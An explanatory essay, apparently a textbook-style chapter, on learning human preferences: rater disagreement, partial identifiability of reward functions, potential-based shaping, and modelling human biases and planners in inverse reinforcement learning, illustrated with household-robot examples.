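Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²))

Here μ is an option's mean reward, σ is its spread, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. A large spread is a sign that people disagree about that option or are judging it by different criteria.

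They tested this on comparisons of chatbot answers. Raters had judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, and the model wasn't told which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of cases. A model with a full set of probabilities did so in 13.4% of cases when the researchers scored each answer by a pessimistic estimate, near the bottom of its predicted range, but in 32.1% when they used the average instead. The improvement therefore came from the pessimistic scoring, which requires a predicted range. On harmless prompts, the model with pessimistic scoring picked the more helpful answer 66.2% of the time, against 68.2% for the ordinary model.

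A cautious robot is biased towards options that nobody strongly dislikes, so a few people who hate the open shelf could keep everyone's mugs in the cupboard. This caution makes sense when handling broken glass but is questionable when deciding where mugs go. The spread also doesn't show who wants what, so the robot can detect a disagreement without being able to serve either side.

The robot could also ask the user. This gives the clearest evidence of what that person wants, but it takes their time, and they may tire of a robot that asks about every object. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) presents a system that consults a language model instead when its small model of the user is uncertain. This saves the user's time, but a language model's answers reflect what people usually do, so they help least when the user is unusual.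 The benchmark was also generated by a language model, so it can't show how well the system handles real people's habits.

### When averaging is acceptable

Averaging works well when people are aiming at the same answer and miss it in different directions. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, ordinary preference learning ranks options by their average value if the random variation added by hidden context is independent and has the same spread for every option. Gymnastics judging comes close to meeting that condition, though judges' errors are larger for mediocre routines. A backflip by Hopper, a simulated robot, probably does too, because few people have a personal stake in how it lands.

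Following the majority's preference is also acceptable when the disagreement matters little to anyone. A robot that keeps the spoons where most people keep them will slightly annoy some users, but they can move the spoons once.

Averaging is hard to defend when a small group has much more to lose. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-advice chatbot whose mostly well-off users prefer not to read about a grant for poorer students. Training on their comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but badly hurts the few who need it. Likewise, in a shared house, four people who think the mugs look neater on a high shelf could outvote a fifth who can't reach it.

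There is also little reason to average people's judgements when the robot can treat people separately. *EgoAsk* (2026), a paper on teaching household robots about personal belongings, describes earlier systems that learn who owns an object and limit what the robot may do with it. Knowing who owns what would resolve many household disagreements without voting. If the papers on the desk belong to one person, the robot needs that person's view of whether they are a mess. A thousand other people's comparisons of tidy desks are only a guide until the robot can ask the owner.

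## Why the same behaviour fits many reward functions

A robot that knows who owns the papers on the desk still has to work out what that person values. Even if the owner has settled preferences and makes no systematic mistakes, a lifetime of recordings of them would not determine their reward function, because many reward functions lead to exactly the same behaviour. Researchers call such a reward function *partially identifiable*, meaning that unlimited data would rule out some candidates but leave more than one.

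### Rewards that fit any behaviour

The simplest candidate is the reward of zero for everything, which makes all behaviour optimal. Any other constant reward works equally well.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) describes a reward function that is positive for whatever the person did in each state and zero for every other action. A reward function of this kind fits the behaviour of someone who tidies a room, and another fits that of someone who empties the bin onto the carpet. A robot can maximise such a reward only by copying the person, and the reward gives no guidance in states the person never reached.

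If the person is Boltzmann-rational, a constant reward would make them choose uniformly at random, so any visible preference rules out a constant reward. But many other reward functions still fit the behaviour.

### Adding a potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified a large family of changes to a reward that leave the best policy as it was. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential. Then add this to the reward at every step:

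γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Over a whole trajectory, nearly all the added terms cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the next, discounted by γ, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so the total changes by −Φ(s₀), whatever the robot does.

Suppose a dirty room has a potential of −1, a clean room has a potential of 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The added reward is then 1 for cleaning the room, −0.99 for messing it up, 0.01 for each step of leaving it dirty and 0 for each step of keeping it clean. A robot that starts in a dirty room and cleans it once earns a total of 1. A robot that never cleans earns 0.01 at every step, which also adds up to 1 after discounting, and a robot that cleans the room and messes it up again forever earns the same total. The added reward gives no more incentive to clean than a reward of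 zero, so an engineer who finds "+1 for cleaning" in a learned reward can't conclude that the person wanted a clean room.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that going round in a loop can earn reward, although this result is often described as meaning that it earns nothing. In the example, one round of cleaning and messing up earns about 0.02, and the robot gains no advantage only because waiting for two steps would have earned the same. If the session stops after a fixed time, nothing cancels the last potential, so the robot has a reason to finish with a clean room. Designers usually avoid this by setting the potential to zero in every final state.

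Ng, Harada and Russell wanted to speed up a learner's training by adding rewards that guide it without changing the behaviour it eventually learns. They proved that the only added terms that leave this behaviour unchanged in every environment are potential-based ones, in which some function of the state is discounted at the next state and its value at the current state is subtracted. Someone inferring a reward from a person's behaviour therefore can't tell whether the person's reward includes such a term.

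### A cleaner with only two routes

A reward with only two weights can also be ambiguous. In the earlier example with three cleaning routes, the person's choices gave a weight of 1.04 for each patch of dirt removed and −3.12 for each broken vase. That calculation relied on the person sometimes doing nothing. Now suppose they must take either route A, which removes three patches and breaks a vase, or route B, which removes two patches and breaks nothing. They choose B eight times as often as A.

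Route A differs from route B by one extra patch and one broken vase. The Boltzmann formula therefore gives a single equation:

dirt weight + vase weight = −ln(8) ≈ −2.08

Any two weights with this sum fit the data perfectly. The table shows three such pairs and the reward each would give for leaving the room alone if that became an option.

| Person | Dirt weight | Vase weight | Route A | Route B | Leave the room alone |
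|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes cleaning and values vases | 1.04 | −3.12 | 0 | 2.08 | 0 |
| Is indifferent to dirt but values vases | 0 | −2.08 | −2.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Hates cleaning and mildly enjoys breaking vases | −3 | 0.92 | −8.08 | −6 | 0 |

All three people take route B eight times as often as route A. The one who hates cleaning favours route B because it involves less cleaning. A million recordings would give a more precise estimate of the sum, but would not show how much of it comes from dirt and how much from vases.

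A robot that only has to choose between A and B can use any of these sets of weights, because B's reward is 2.08 higher than A's in every row. If leaving the room alone is also an option, a robot with the first set would clean, while one with the last set would leave the dirt. In a clean room with a vase in it, a robot with the last set would break the vase.

How much a robot can learn about a reward from behaviour in one room therefore depends on how the room's options differ. Larian and colleagues make this precise for rewards built from features. They describe two grids with the same features but different layouts. Every reward that fits the best behaviour in the first grid also fits the best behaviour in the second, but some rewards that fit in the second do not fit in the first. So a robot taught in the first grid can safely move to the second, but it may fail if it is taught in the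 second and moved to the first.

### When the ambiguity does no harm

In the doctoral thesis *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse (2025) worked out exactly which rewards fit a person's behaviour under the standard models of behaviour. If the person is Boltzmann-rational, two rewards fit the same behaviour only if they differ by a potential term, a change that leaves every action's average reward the same, or both. All the rewards that fit then rank policies in the same order, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. The result assumes unlimited data and a person who behaves exactly as the model predicts.

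A perfectly optimal person's behaviour shows which policies are best, provided that the person sometimes takes each action that is tied for best. In all except the smallest environments, though, it doesn't show how the other policies rank. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that reinforcement learning often stops at a policy that isn't the best one, so the ranking of the others affects what the robot does.

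Two reward functions that produce the same behaviour in one environment can produce different behaviour in another. Skalse illustrates this with a robot on a slippery grid. When the robot tries to move right, it is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these outcomes, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 for an attempt to move right. If the rewards for moving left are the same with the signs reversed, the two functions produce identical behaviour on the slippery grid. On a dry grid, the robot always moves in the direction it tries to, so it goes right under the first function and left under the second.

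Changing the discount factor, γ, can have a similar effect. Suppose a robot can go straight to a door or stop at a cupboard on the way. Adding a reward of 99 for reaching the cupboard and a penalty of 100 on the next step doesn't change the detour's value when γ is 0.99, because 99 − 0.99 × 100 = 0. When γ is 0.9, the same addition makes the detour worth 9 more. Engineers often choose γ to make training work well, and have no particular reason to think the demonstrator used the same value.

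Skalse proved that even a tiny change in how actions work, or in the discount factor, allows two rewards that fit the same behaviour to disagree almost as much as any two rewards can. The discount-factor result requires an environment in which actions make some difference. This is a worst case that includes some very contrived rewards. Few people want a robot to move diagonally but not straight, and the slippery-grid example depends on rewarding where the robot happens to land. If the reward may depend only on the current state and the chosen action, the ambiguity in that example goes away, but the potential terms remain.

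### What a second environment reveals

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch found conditions under which behaviour does determine the reward, apart from a constant that has no effect on behaviour. They assume the person maximises their reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour, equal to λ times the entropy of their choices. Adding this bonus is called *entropy regularisation*, and it leads to the same kind of probabilistic choices as maximum causal entropy.

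They first describe every reward that fits in a single environment:

reward(s, a) = λ ln P(a | s) + v(s) − γ × average of v(next state)

P(a | s) is how often the person takes action a in state s, and v(s) is the total value of being in state s, which can be any number. Setting every v(s) to zero gives a reward that depends only on how often the person took each action, which amounts to telling the robot to copy the person. Counting the unknowns also shows that the person's behaviour does not determine v(s). If a room is either dirty or clean, and two actions are available in each state, there are four rewards to find. The person's behaviour supplies two independent frequencies, which leaves two numbers free, one for each state.

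The underlying problem is that a choice depends on the immediate reward and the value of what follows, and behaviour shows only the two combined. Changing what follows can separate them. Suppose a person decides each evening whether to clean a room. Cleaning has an immediate reward r, which is negative if they dislike the effort, and a room that is still clean in the morning is worth b. If the room stays clean overnight with probability p, and λ is 1, then:

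ln(odds of cleaning) = r + p × b

In a quiet house where p is 0.9, the person cleans 69% of the time, so r + 0.9b is about 0.8. They might enjoy cleaning (r = 0.8) and not care about the result (b = 0), or they might find cleaning very unpleasant (r = −10) and care a great deal about the result (b = 12). If the person then gets a dog, p falls to 0.5 and they clean 50% of the time, which gives r + 0.5b = 0. The only solution to both equations is r = −1 and b = 2, so the person dislikes cleaning but likes a clean room. If p fell to 0.1, they would clean about 31% of the time, whereas someone who simply enjoyed cleaning would still clean 69% of the time.

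Cao and colleagues proved that, in general, two sufficiently different environments are enough, and that observing behaviour for the same reward under two discount factors can also be enough. They warn that small errors in the data can have large effects when the environments are too similar. In the example, measuring the cleaning rate about two percentage points too high in the quiet house raises the estimate of b by 0.25. If the other house had a p of 0.88 instead of 0.5, the same error would raise the estimate by 5.

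Observing a person in one environment can be enough to recover their reward function under stronger assumptions. If the reward depends only on the state of the room and not on what the person does, Cao and colleagues give an exact condition for when it can be recovered. This assumption can be tested, because some behaviour is inconsistent with any such reward, but it is doubtful for housework, where effort matters. A known deadline can also help if the reward doesn't change over time. Close to the deadline, the future matters less, so the person's choices reveal more about their immediate rewards.

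Comparisons can be less ambiguous than demonstrations. Skalse and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons between clips of any length determine the reward of every possible step, if people's errors follow the Boltzmann formula exactly. The result depends on people making errors, because how often they pick the worse clip shows how close the two are in reward, whereas perfect answers would show only which is better. But comparing clips of equal length, like those used to teach Hopper its backflip, can't reveal a constant added to every step's reward, and people's real errors are unlikely to follow the formula exactly.

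### Choosing which environments to show

If a second environment helps, a researcher with many available could try to pick the most useful. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, presented a method in which the learner makes this choice. It has two phases:

1. *Warm-up.* The expert demonstrates the task in each available environment in turn, until the learner has a rough estimate of the reward.
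2. *Active choice.* For each environment, the learner calculates how strongly the best behaviour there depends on the parts of the reward that it knows least about. It requests the next demonstration where this dependence is greatest, updates its estimate and repeats.

Their guarantee concerns the environment in which the learned reward performs worst. After the warm-up, doubling the number of demonstrations roughly halves the shortfall there. A larger set of environments lengthens the warm-up but doesn't slow this rate. In an environment outside the set, there may be an additional error that more demonstrations can't remove, because none of the available environments reveals the relevant part of the reward.

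Villin and colleagues tested the method on small, randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. Each learner received 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments and was then tested on 1,000 new environments. The table shows the worst shortfall in reward, multiplied by 100; lower is better. In the "evenly varied" sets, the environments all differed strongly from one another. The "mixed" sets contained some similar environments and some unusual ones.

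| How the learner used its demonstrations | Evenly varied set | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier method for choosing environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment, inferring a reward | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| One environment, copying the behaviour | 15.05 | 20.01 |

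Most of the improvement in the evenly varied sets comes from variety, as taking each environment in turn does nearly as well as choosing. Choosing matters more in the mixed sets. The last two rows show that when all the demonstrations came from one environment, the inferred reward did *worse* in new environments than copying the expert. This is a problem for anyone who infers a reward because they expect it to carry over to new environments.

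Another test used sets of 100 random mazes, in which the expert preferred some goals to others. Without a warm-up, active choice did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often selected unsolvable mazes. When walls block every goal in an otherwise open maze, the expert wanders at random, which shows that all the other squares are equally good. Active choice did best without the warm-up, although the theoretical guarantee depends on it.

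The experts in these tests were programs that followed the assumed model of behaviour, and the learner was given the list of features and told how random the expert's choices were. Villin and colleagues intend the method for settings where changing the environment takes less effort than recording a demonstration, such as a laboratory where it is easy to move objects or change their weight. Few people would rearrange their furniture at home so that a robot could learn their preferences.

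### Picking one reward from those that fit

In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) observe that the most popular methods pick an arbitrary reward function from those that fit the data and treat it as the true one, without estimating how much harm this could do.

In the two-route example, route A cleans exactly one more patch and breaks exactly one more vase than route B, so every update in the standard training loop changes both weights by the same amount. If both weights start at zero, they both finish at −1.04. These are also the smallest weights that fit, measured by the sum of their squares, so a preference for simple rewards would select them too. But these weights penalise cleaning, so a robot that follows them will leave the room alone if it can.

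Averaging the candidates gives the same answer. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), also by Lazzati and Metelli, proposes the average, or centroid, of all the rewards that fit, and gives formulas for it under three models of behaviour. If both cleaning weights can lie anywhere between −5 and 5, their averages are again −1.04. Averaging treats all the candidates as equally plausible, including those that reward breaking vases.

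A *prior* avoids this by making some rewards more plausible than others before the robot sees any data. Most people like clean rooms and unbroken vases, so a sensible prior would favour a positive dirt weight and a negative vase weight. In ordinary statistical problems, enough data outweighs the prior, but Skalse notes that this doesn't happen when the data leave the answer ambiguous. However many times the person takes route B, the relative weights of dirt and vases will come from the prior, and they will be wrong for anyone with unusual tastes.

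*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses a different kind of outside knowledge, a baseline policy known or assumed to be much worse than the demonstrations. Among the reward functions that fit the demonstrations, the method picks the one that puts the widest gap between them and the baseline. If the baseline is leaving the room alone, this favours a positive dirt weight. The designer has in effect told the robot that the person prefers the room cleaned, which the recordings didn't show.

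In their paper on robustness, Lazzati and Metelli propose keeping all the candidate reward functions and choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss across them. Abbeel and Ng's feature matching already works like this, since a robot with the same feature totals as the person earns the same reward whatever the weights are. In the two-route example, with both weights again limited to between −5 and 5, taking route B could earn up to 10 points less than the best option, if the person hates cleaning. Leaving the room alone could earn at most 5.8 points less. A robot that follows this rule and must commit to one option therefore leaves the room alone.

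This caution has drawbacks. The result depends on the limits someone sets for the weights, the calculation is difficult for many tasks, and Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm applies only to judging how much better one policy is than another. But the worst possible loss is still useful because it shows whether the data are good enough for the job. If the robot can choose only between A and B, route B has a worst possible loss of zero and the robot can go ahead. If it can also leave the room alone, a possible loss of 5.8 is a reason to ask the person. A single reliable comparison between route B and an untouched room would be enough. If the person prefers route B, the dirt weight must be positive, and route B is then the best option under every remaining candidate.

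## Telling what people want from the mistakes they make

Someone leaves the dishes in the sink almost every night. They may prefer an evening's rest to a clean kitchen. They may want the dishes done but put them off and regret it in the morning. Or they may expect a housemate to wash up, not knowing that the housemate is away. A reminder would annoy someone who prefers to rest and help someone who procrastinates. Someone who is counting on the housemate only needs to be told that the housemate is away.

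The Boltzmann formula can't distinguish between these explanations, because it treats every mistake as random. If the person leaves the dishes nine nights in ten, the formula makes the reward for leaving them ln(9), or about 2.2, higher than the reward for washing up, whatever the reason. Even when a person makes no mistakes, many reward functions fit their behaviour. Systematic mistakes add another ambiguity that is harder to remove.

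### Splitting behaviour into a reward and a planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function plus a *planner*. The planner is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including the person's reasoning, biases and false beliefs:

planner(reward) = policy

A robot sees only the policy and has to work out both of the other parts. For someone who always leaves the dishes, all of these combinations fit:

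| Planner | Reward for washing up | Reward for leaving the dishes |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the option with the higher reward | 0 | 1 |
| Picks the option with the lower reward | 0 | −1 |
| Ignores the reward and leaves the dishes | Any number | Any number |
| Gives in to tiredness every evening | 1 | 0 |

The same trick works for any behaviour. If a planner with reward R fits the behaviour, so does a planner with reward −R that reverses the sign of its reward and then acts as the first planner would. A planner that ignores its reward and always produces the observed behaviour fits every reward function. Without assumptions about the planner, then, behaviour can't rule out any reward function.

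The robot can't avoid the problem by choosing a cautious policy. Suppose that under R, the best policy earns 10, the worst earns 0, and the robot's policy earns 7, so it falls short by 3. If the true reward is −R, the best policy earns 0 and the robot's earns −7, so it falls short by 7. The two shortfalls always add up to the full range between the best and worst policies, so at least one of them is half of that range or more. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem of this kind to show that, for every policy, some reward that fits the person's behaviour makes the robot's shortfall at least half the largest possible.

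### Why neither more data nor simplicity helps

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the robot already knows what the person would do in every situation, so it would learn nothing more by watching them for longer.

A second environment can solve the earlier problem, but not this one. The example of the person who gets a dog assumed that they planned in the same Boltzmann-rational way with and without the dog. If the planner is unknown, someone with the opposite reward and the opposite planner would behave the same as that person, with or without the dog.

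Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand. Her opponent, Bob, can beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting confidently. Alice stays in. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that she will probably lose. Examining her brain might show which explanation is right, but only if someone already knew which activity represented the cards and which represented Bob's confidence. In practice, people would watch how Alice plays when she knows Bob's hand. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that drawing a conclusion from this already requires assumptions about how she plans.

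Perhaps the robot could choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and their argument runs as follows:

1. Any explanation that fits can generate the person's policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone.
2. "The person has this policy and a reward of zero" takes only slightly more code than the policy. It is therefore close to the shortest explanation possible.
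3. A realistic explanation needs extra information about how strong each bias is. In one experiment, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.
4. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the program. Simplicity therefore can't separate a realistic reward from its opposite.

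They prove the second and fourth steps for any programming language that can express these small changes briefly. The third step is a conjecture, which they support partly by pointing out that centuries of work on human rationality have produced no simple theory of it. The conjecture seems likely to be true, but the fourth step doesn't need it and is enough on its own to show that we can't rely on simplicity to tell what people want.

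People still judge each other's mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs, not learned from observing behaviour, about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. They call these beliefs *normative assumptions*.

A weak assumption of this kind easily rules out some of the theorem's explanations. If people get what they want more often than they would by chance, nobody spends their life pursuing what they hate. The practical difficulty is choosing between explanations that are all believable. For example, the assumption doesn't show whether the person with the dirty dishes is resting or procrastinating, because both are common.

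### Why better predictions are not enough

Christiano, the first author of the 2017 backflip paper, describes the "easy goal inference problem" in an essay on the AI Alignment Forum. A robot with unlimited computing power is given a table of what a person would do after any series of observations, and has to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano considers even this version far from solved.

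The table predicts the person's behaviour perfectly, so a robot that followed it would also leave the dishes in the sink. To do better than the person, the robot must know which parts of the person's behaviour not to copy. A more accurate model of the person doesn't provide this knowledge, because the most accurate model reproduces the mistakes too. Christiano therefore calls the model of human error "the main affair". In the earlier example with three cleaning routes, the robot broke fewer vases than the person only because the Boltzmann formula gave it a model of human error.

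Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow tasks where people behave almost rationally, such as driving from one place to another. They probably also work for breaking vases, since few people do it on purpose. They don't work for designing a city or running a company. Christiano doubts that describing how people fall short of rationality is any easier than describing their behaviour completely. Leaving the dishes presents the same difficulty on a small scale.

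### Modelling particular mistakes

One reply is to describe the mistakes that people are known to make. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modelled false beliefs and a form of impatience called *hyperbolic discounting*. Under this model, a reward U that is d steps away is currently worth:

U / (1 + kd)

The constant k sets how impatient the person is. Someone who discounts by this formula may abandon their own plans, which doesn't happen with the usual discount factor γ. Suppose washing up in the evening takes 3 units of effort, a clean kitchen the next morning is worth b, and k is 1. In the afternoon, the effort is one step away and the clean kitchen is two steps away, so the person intends to wash up if b/3 is more than 3/2, which means b is above 4.5. In the evening, the effort is immediate and the clean kitchen is one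 step away, so they wash up only if b/2 is more than 3, which means b is above 6.

If the person puts out the rubber gloves in the afternoon and then leaves the dishes, b must be between 4.5 and 6. A robot that assumed no discounting would conclude that b is below 3. If k were 3, the range would be 5.25 to 12. The robot therefore has to estimate the person's impatience, k, as well as how much they want clean dishes, b.

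In an example from Evans and colleagues, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café for lunch, but passes a doughnut shop and stops there instead. She probably didn't set out for doughnuts, because another branch of the same shop was closer to where she started. Beth foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The researchers' program calculates how probable many combinations of preferences, beliefs and impatience are, given the person's path.

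In a test with three trips, the person ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that they preferred the café, while a version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that they preferred doughnuts. Although 0.59 is not much better than a coin toss, the result shows that people don't necessarily prefer the option they choose most often.

False beliefs make it even harder to infer what people want. Beth could also have taken her detour because she was walking to a noodle shop that she didn't know was closed, much as someone could leave dishes dirty because they are relying on a housemate to wash them.

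Evans and colleagues checked the model against people's everyday judgement by asking 120 people to rate explanations of the two walks. Temptation received the highest ratings in both cases. The raters had seen two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café, so they weren't judging from the two walks alone. Alice and Beth are invented, so nobody could ask them what they wanted. The experiment supports the claim that the model's normative assumptions about temptation match people's, but it can't test whether those assumptions are right.

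The larger weakness is that the designer has to choose the right bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a robot that modelled only hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the unfinished paper so that the student could start again.

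### Learning how a person plans

Shah and colleagues instead tried to learn the planner from data, representing it as a neural network that takes a map of the surroundings and a reward function and outputs a policy. If the reward is known, they can train the network until it plans as the person does. They can also start from a known planner and adjust the reward until the predicted behaviour matches the person's.

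Learning both at once runs into Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, so Shah and colleagues added assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, and then tried two ways of ruling out absurd planners:

- *Known rewards.* The learner first sees tasks in which it knows what the person wants. It learns their planner from these and uses it to infer rewards in other tasks.
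- *Near-optimal behaviour.* The learner has no known rewards but assumes that the person is fairly good at the task. It keeps the planner close to an optimal one and adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

A robot could learn how someone plans by watching them play a board game, where it knows they want to win, and then use this to infer what they want in the kitchen. This only works if the person plans the same way in both, and someone who plans well at chess may still put off washing the dishes. Shah and colleagues themselves think that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

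They tested the idea on small grids with simulated demonstrators. Some gave in to nearby temptations, some misjudged the risk of slipping onto a bad square, and others could only see rewards that were close by. Learning the planner led to better inferences than assuming the wrong planner. However, the neural network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and this hurt the inferences far more than learning the biases helped them. An exact planner based on a slightly wrong model of the person worked better, even when the learner was given the rewards for some tasks.

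This result partly reflects the planning networks available in 2019, and Shah and colleagues expected their method to improve as the networks did. But better networks would not remove the need for assumptions. Shah and colleagues recommend combining data with what is already known about human biases.

### Limiting how costly the mistakes can be

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) requires only a limit, ε, on how far each demonstrator's total reward can fall below the best possible, rather than a description of people's mistakes. The method keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits.

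Suppose two housemates want the same things and have three chores to choose from, washing up, sweeping and sorting the post, whose rewards add up to 1. Anna always washes up, Ben always sweeps, and each earns at most 0.2 less than the best chore would give. If washing up had a reward of 0.8 and the other chores 0.1 each, Ben would earn 0.7 less than the best, so the method rejects those rewards. Rewards of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1 fit both housemates, but so does a third for each chore, which is why the method also needs the baseline policy mentioned earlier.

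Adding more people can shrink the set of possible rewards but never enlarge it. The paper proves two guarantees about how close this set comes to the set of rewards that would explain an ideal demonstrator. One applies when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost ideally and their limits are small. The other applies even if no one is close to ideal, as long as every seriously wrong reward would push at least one demonstrator over their limit, and that limit is close to the person's actual shortfall under a correct reward.

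Maximum-entropy methods and methods based on ranking demonstrations have no such guarantee. The paper constructs examples in which the error of both stays fixed while the bound on its own method's error becomes as small as desired. It also reports that its method did better than these methods in a grid world and in training a language model.

Useful limits may have to be very tight. Suppose earlier demonstrators covered 100 combinations of situation and action, and a new demonstrator spends 20% of the time on other combinations. One of the paper's theorems guarantees that the new demonstrator will rule out more reward functions if their limit is below 0.2/100, or 0.002. This is less strict than it looks, because the rewards for all the combinations add up to 1, so most of them must be tiny. The new demonstrator may also help with a looser limit, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

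The method rules out absurd explanations, since someone who pursued the worst outcome would exceed any reasonable limit on the shortfall. But somebody has to set that limit. A limit that is too small excludes the true reward, and one that is too large excludes hardly anything. A supervisor might use test scores to estimate the limit for a skill such as driving a robot arm. The limit is harder to estimate for someone who leaves the dishes, because their shortfall is zero if that is what they want but may be large if they are procrastinating. Estimating it requires knowing what the person wants, which is what the robot was supposed to find out.

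### People who are still learning

Some mistakes disappear with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from two kinds of learner who start out making poor choices and improve.

A *no-regret* learner's average shortfall per choice, compared with always using the best option, shrinks towards zero. Suppose someone tries different programmes on a new dishwasher, and their shortfalls over 100 evenings add up to 10. A robot that copies their choice from the evening before repeats their mistakes one evening later. It has nothing to copy on the first evening, so if no single choice can fall short by more than 1, its total shortfall is at most 11.

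But the robot can't learn how much better the best programme is, because someone would settle on the quick wash whether it was slightly or far better than the economy wash. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover the full reward from a no-regret learner. If the quick wash stops working, the robot may be unable to work out which programme to use instead.

The other kind of learner is Boltzmann-rational about their current beliefs, and those beliefs gradually become accurate. Such a person never stops choosing worse options now and then, and, as with comparisons between clips, the frequency of these mistakes shows how much better one option is than another. If the standard Boltzmann formula applies and they end up choosing the quick wash 73% of the time and the economy wash 27%, the quick wash is worth about 1 unit more. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a robot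 can recover the rewards, apart from a constant, from the average frequencies, with an average error that shrinks over time.

Both results depend on people eventually learning to get what they want. That is reasonable for using a dishwasher, which gives quick feedback, but much less so for procrastination, which some people never overcome. If someone put off washing the dishes for ten years, either kind of robot would wrongly conclude that the person prefers them dirty.

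### How far a wrong model can mislead

Every model of a person is wrong to some degree, so the size of the resulting error matters. Skalse worked out exactly which mistakes in the standard models are harmless, assuming unlimited data:

| What the robot assumes | What it needs to get right | Which errors in the assumption are harmless |
|---|---|---|
| The person always acts optimally | The best policies | None |
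| The person is Boltzmann-rational | The best policies | Any, provided that the person takes every action sometimes and the best one most often |
| The person is Boltzmann-rational | The ranking of all policies | Only errors about how random the person's choices are |

The middle row is encouraging. Suppose someone wants clean dishes but forgets about them on 30% of nights, at random. They still wash up on most nights, so a robot that assumes Boltzmann-rational choices will find the right policy even if real forgetting doesn't follow the formula. A procrastinator who washes up on only 10% of nights breaks the condition, because their most common action is not their best one. *Random mistakes mostly do no harm, and systematic ones can reverse the conclusion.*

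Assuming the wrong discount factor is more dangerous. Suppose descaling a kettle takes 5 units of effort and brings a benefit of 0.1 a day, starting the next day. For someone with a discount factor of 0.95, the future benefits are worth 1.9, so they don't bother. A robot that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 would expect them to descale the kettle if the daily benefit were above about 0.05. When they don't, it concludes that the benefit is at most about half its true size.

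In the worst case, the error is much larger. Skalse measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. If the robot's estimate of the person's discount factor, or of how actions change the world, is even slightly wrong, none of the standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5, a value Skalse describes as very large.

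Small errors in the observed behaviour can matter too. If washing up is worth 0.01 more than leaving the dishes, a Boltzmann-rational person washes up on 50.25% of nights. If it is worth 0.01 less, they wash up on 49.75%. A measurement error of half a percentage point is enough to confuse these two reward functions, although they are opposites on Skalse's scale. Skalse proved that every model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward has this weakness.

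This result is less worrying than it sounds, because someone who is almost indifferent to the dishes loses very little if the robot gets their preference backwards. The results about discounting and the effects of actions are harder to dismiss, since they don't depend on near-indifference. Skalse also cites experiments by other researchers in which wrong models of people caused large errors, though the errors shrank as the models improved. Skalse advises using inverse reinforcement learning cautiously, checking the learned rewards carefully and perhaps combining demonstrations with other kinds of data.

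### Letting the person teach and the robot ask

In the methods described so far, the robot only watches the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in their 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, treated the task as a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. Researchers now often call this an *assistance game*. Both do better if the robot learns the reward, so the robot has a reason to ask questions when it can, and the person has a reason to teach.

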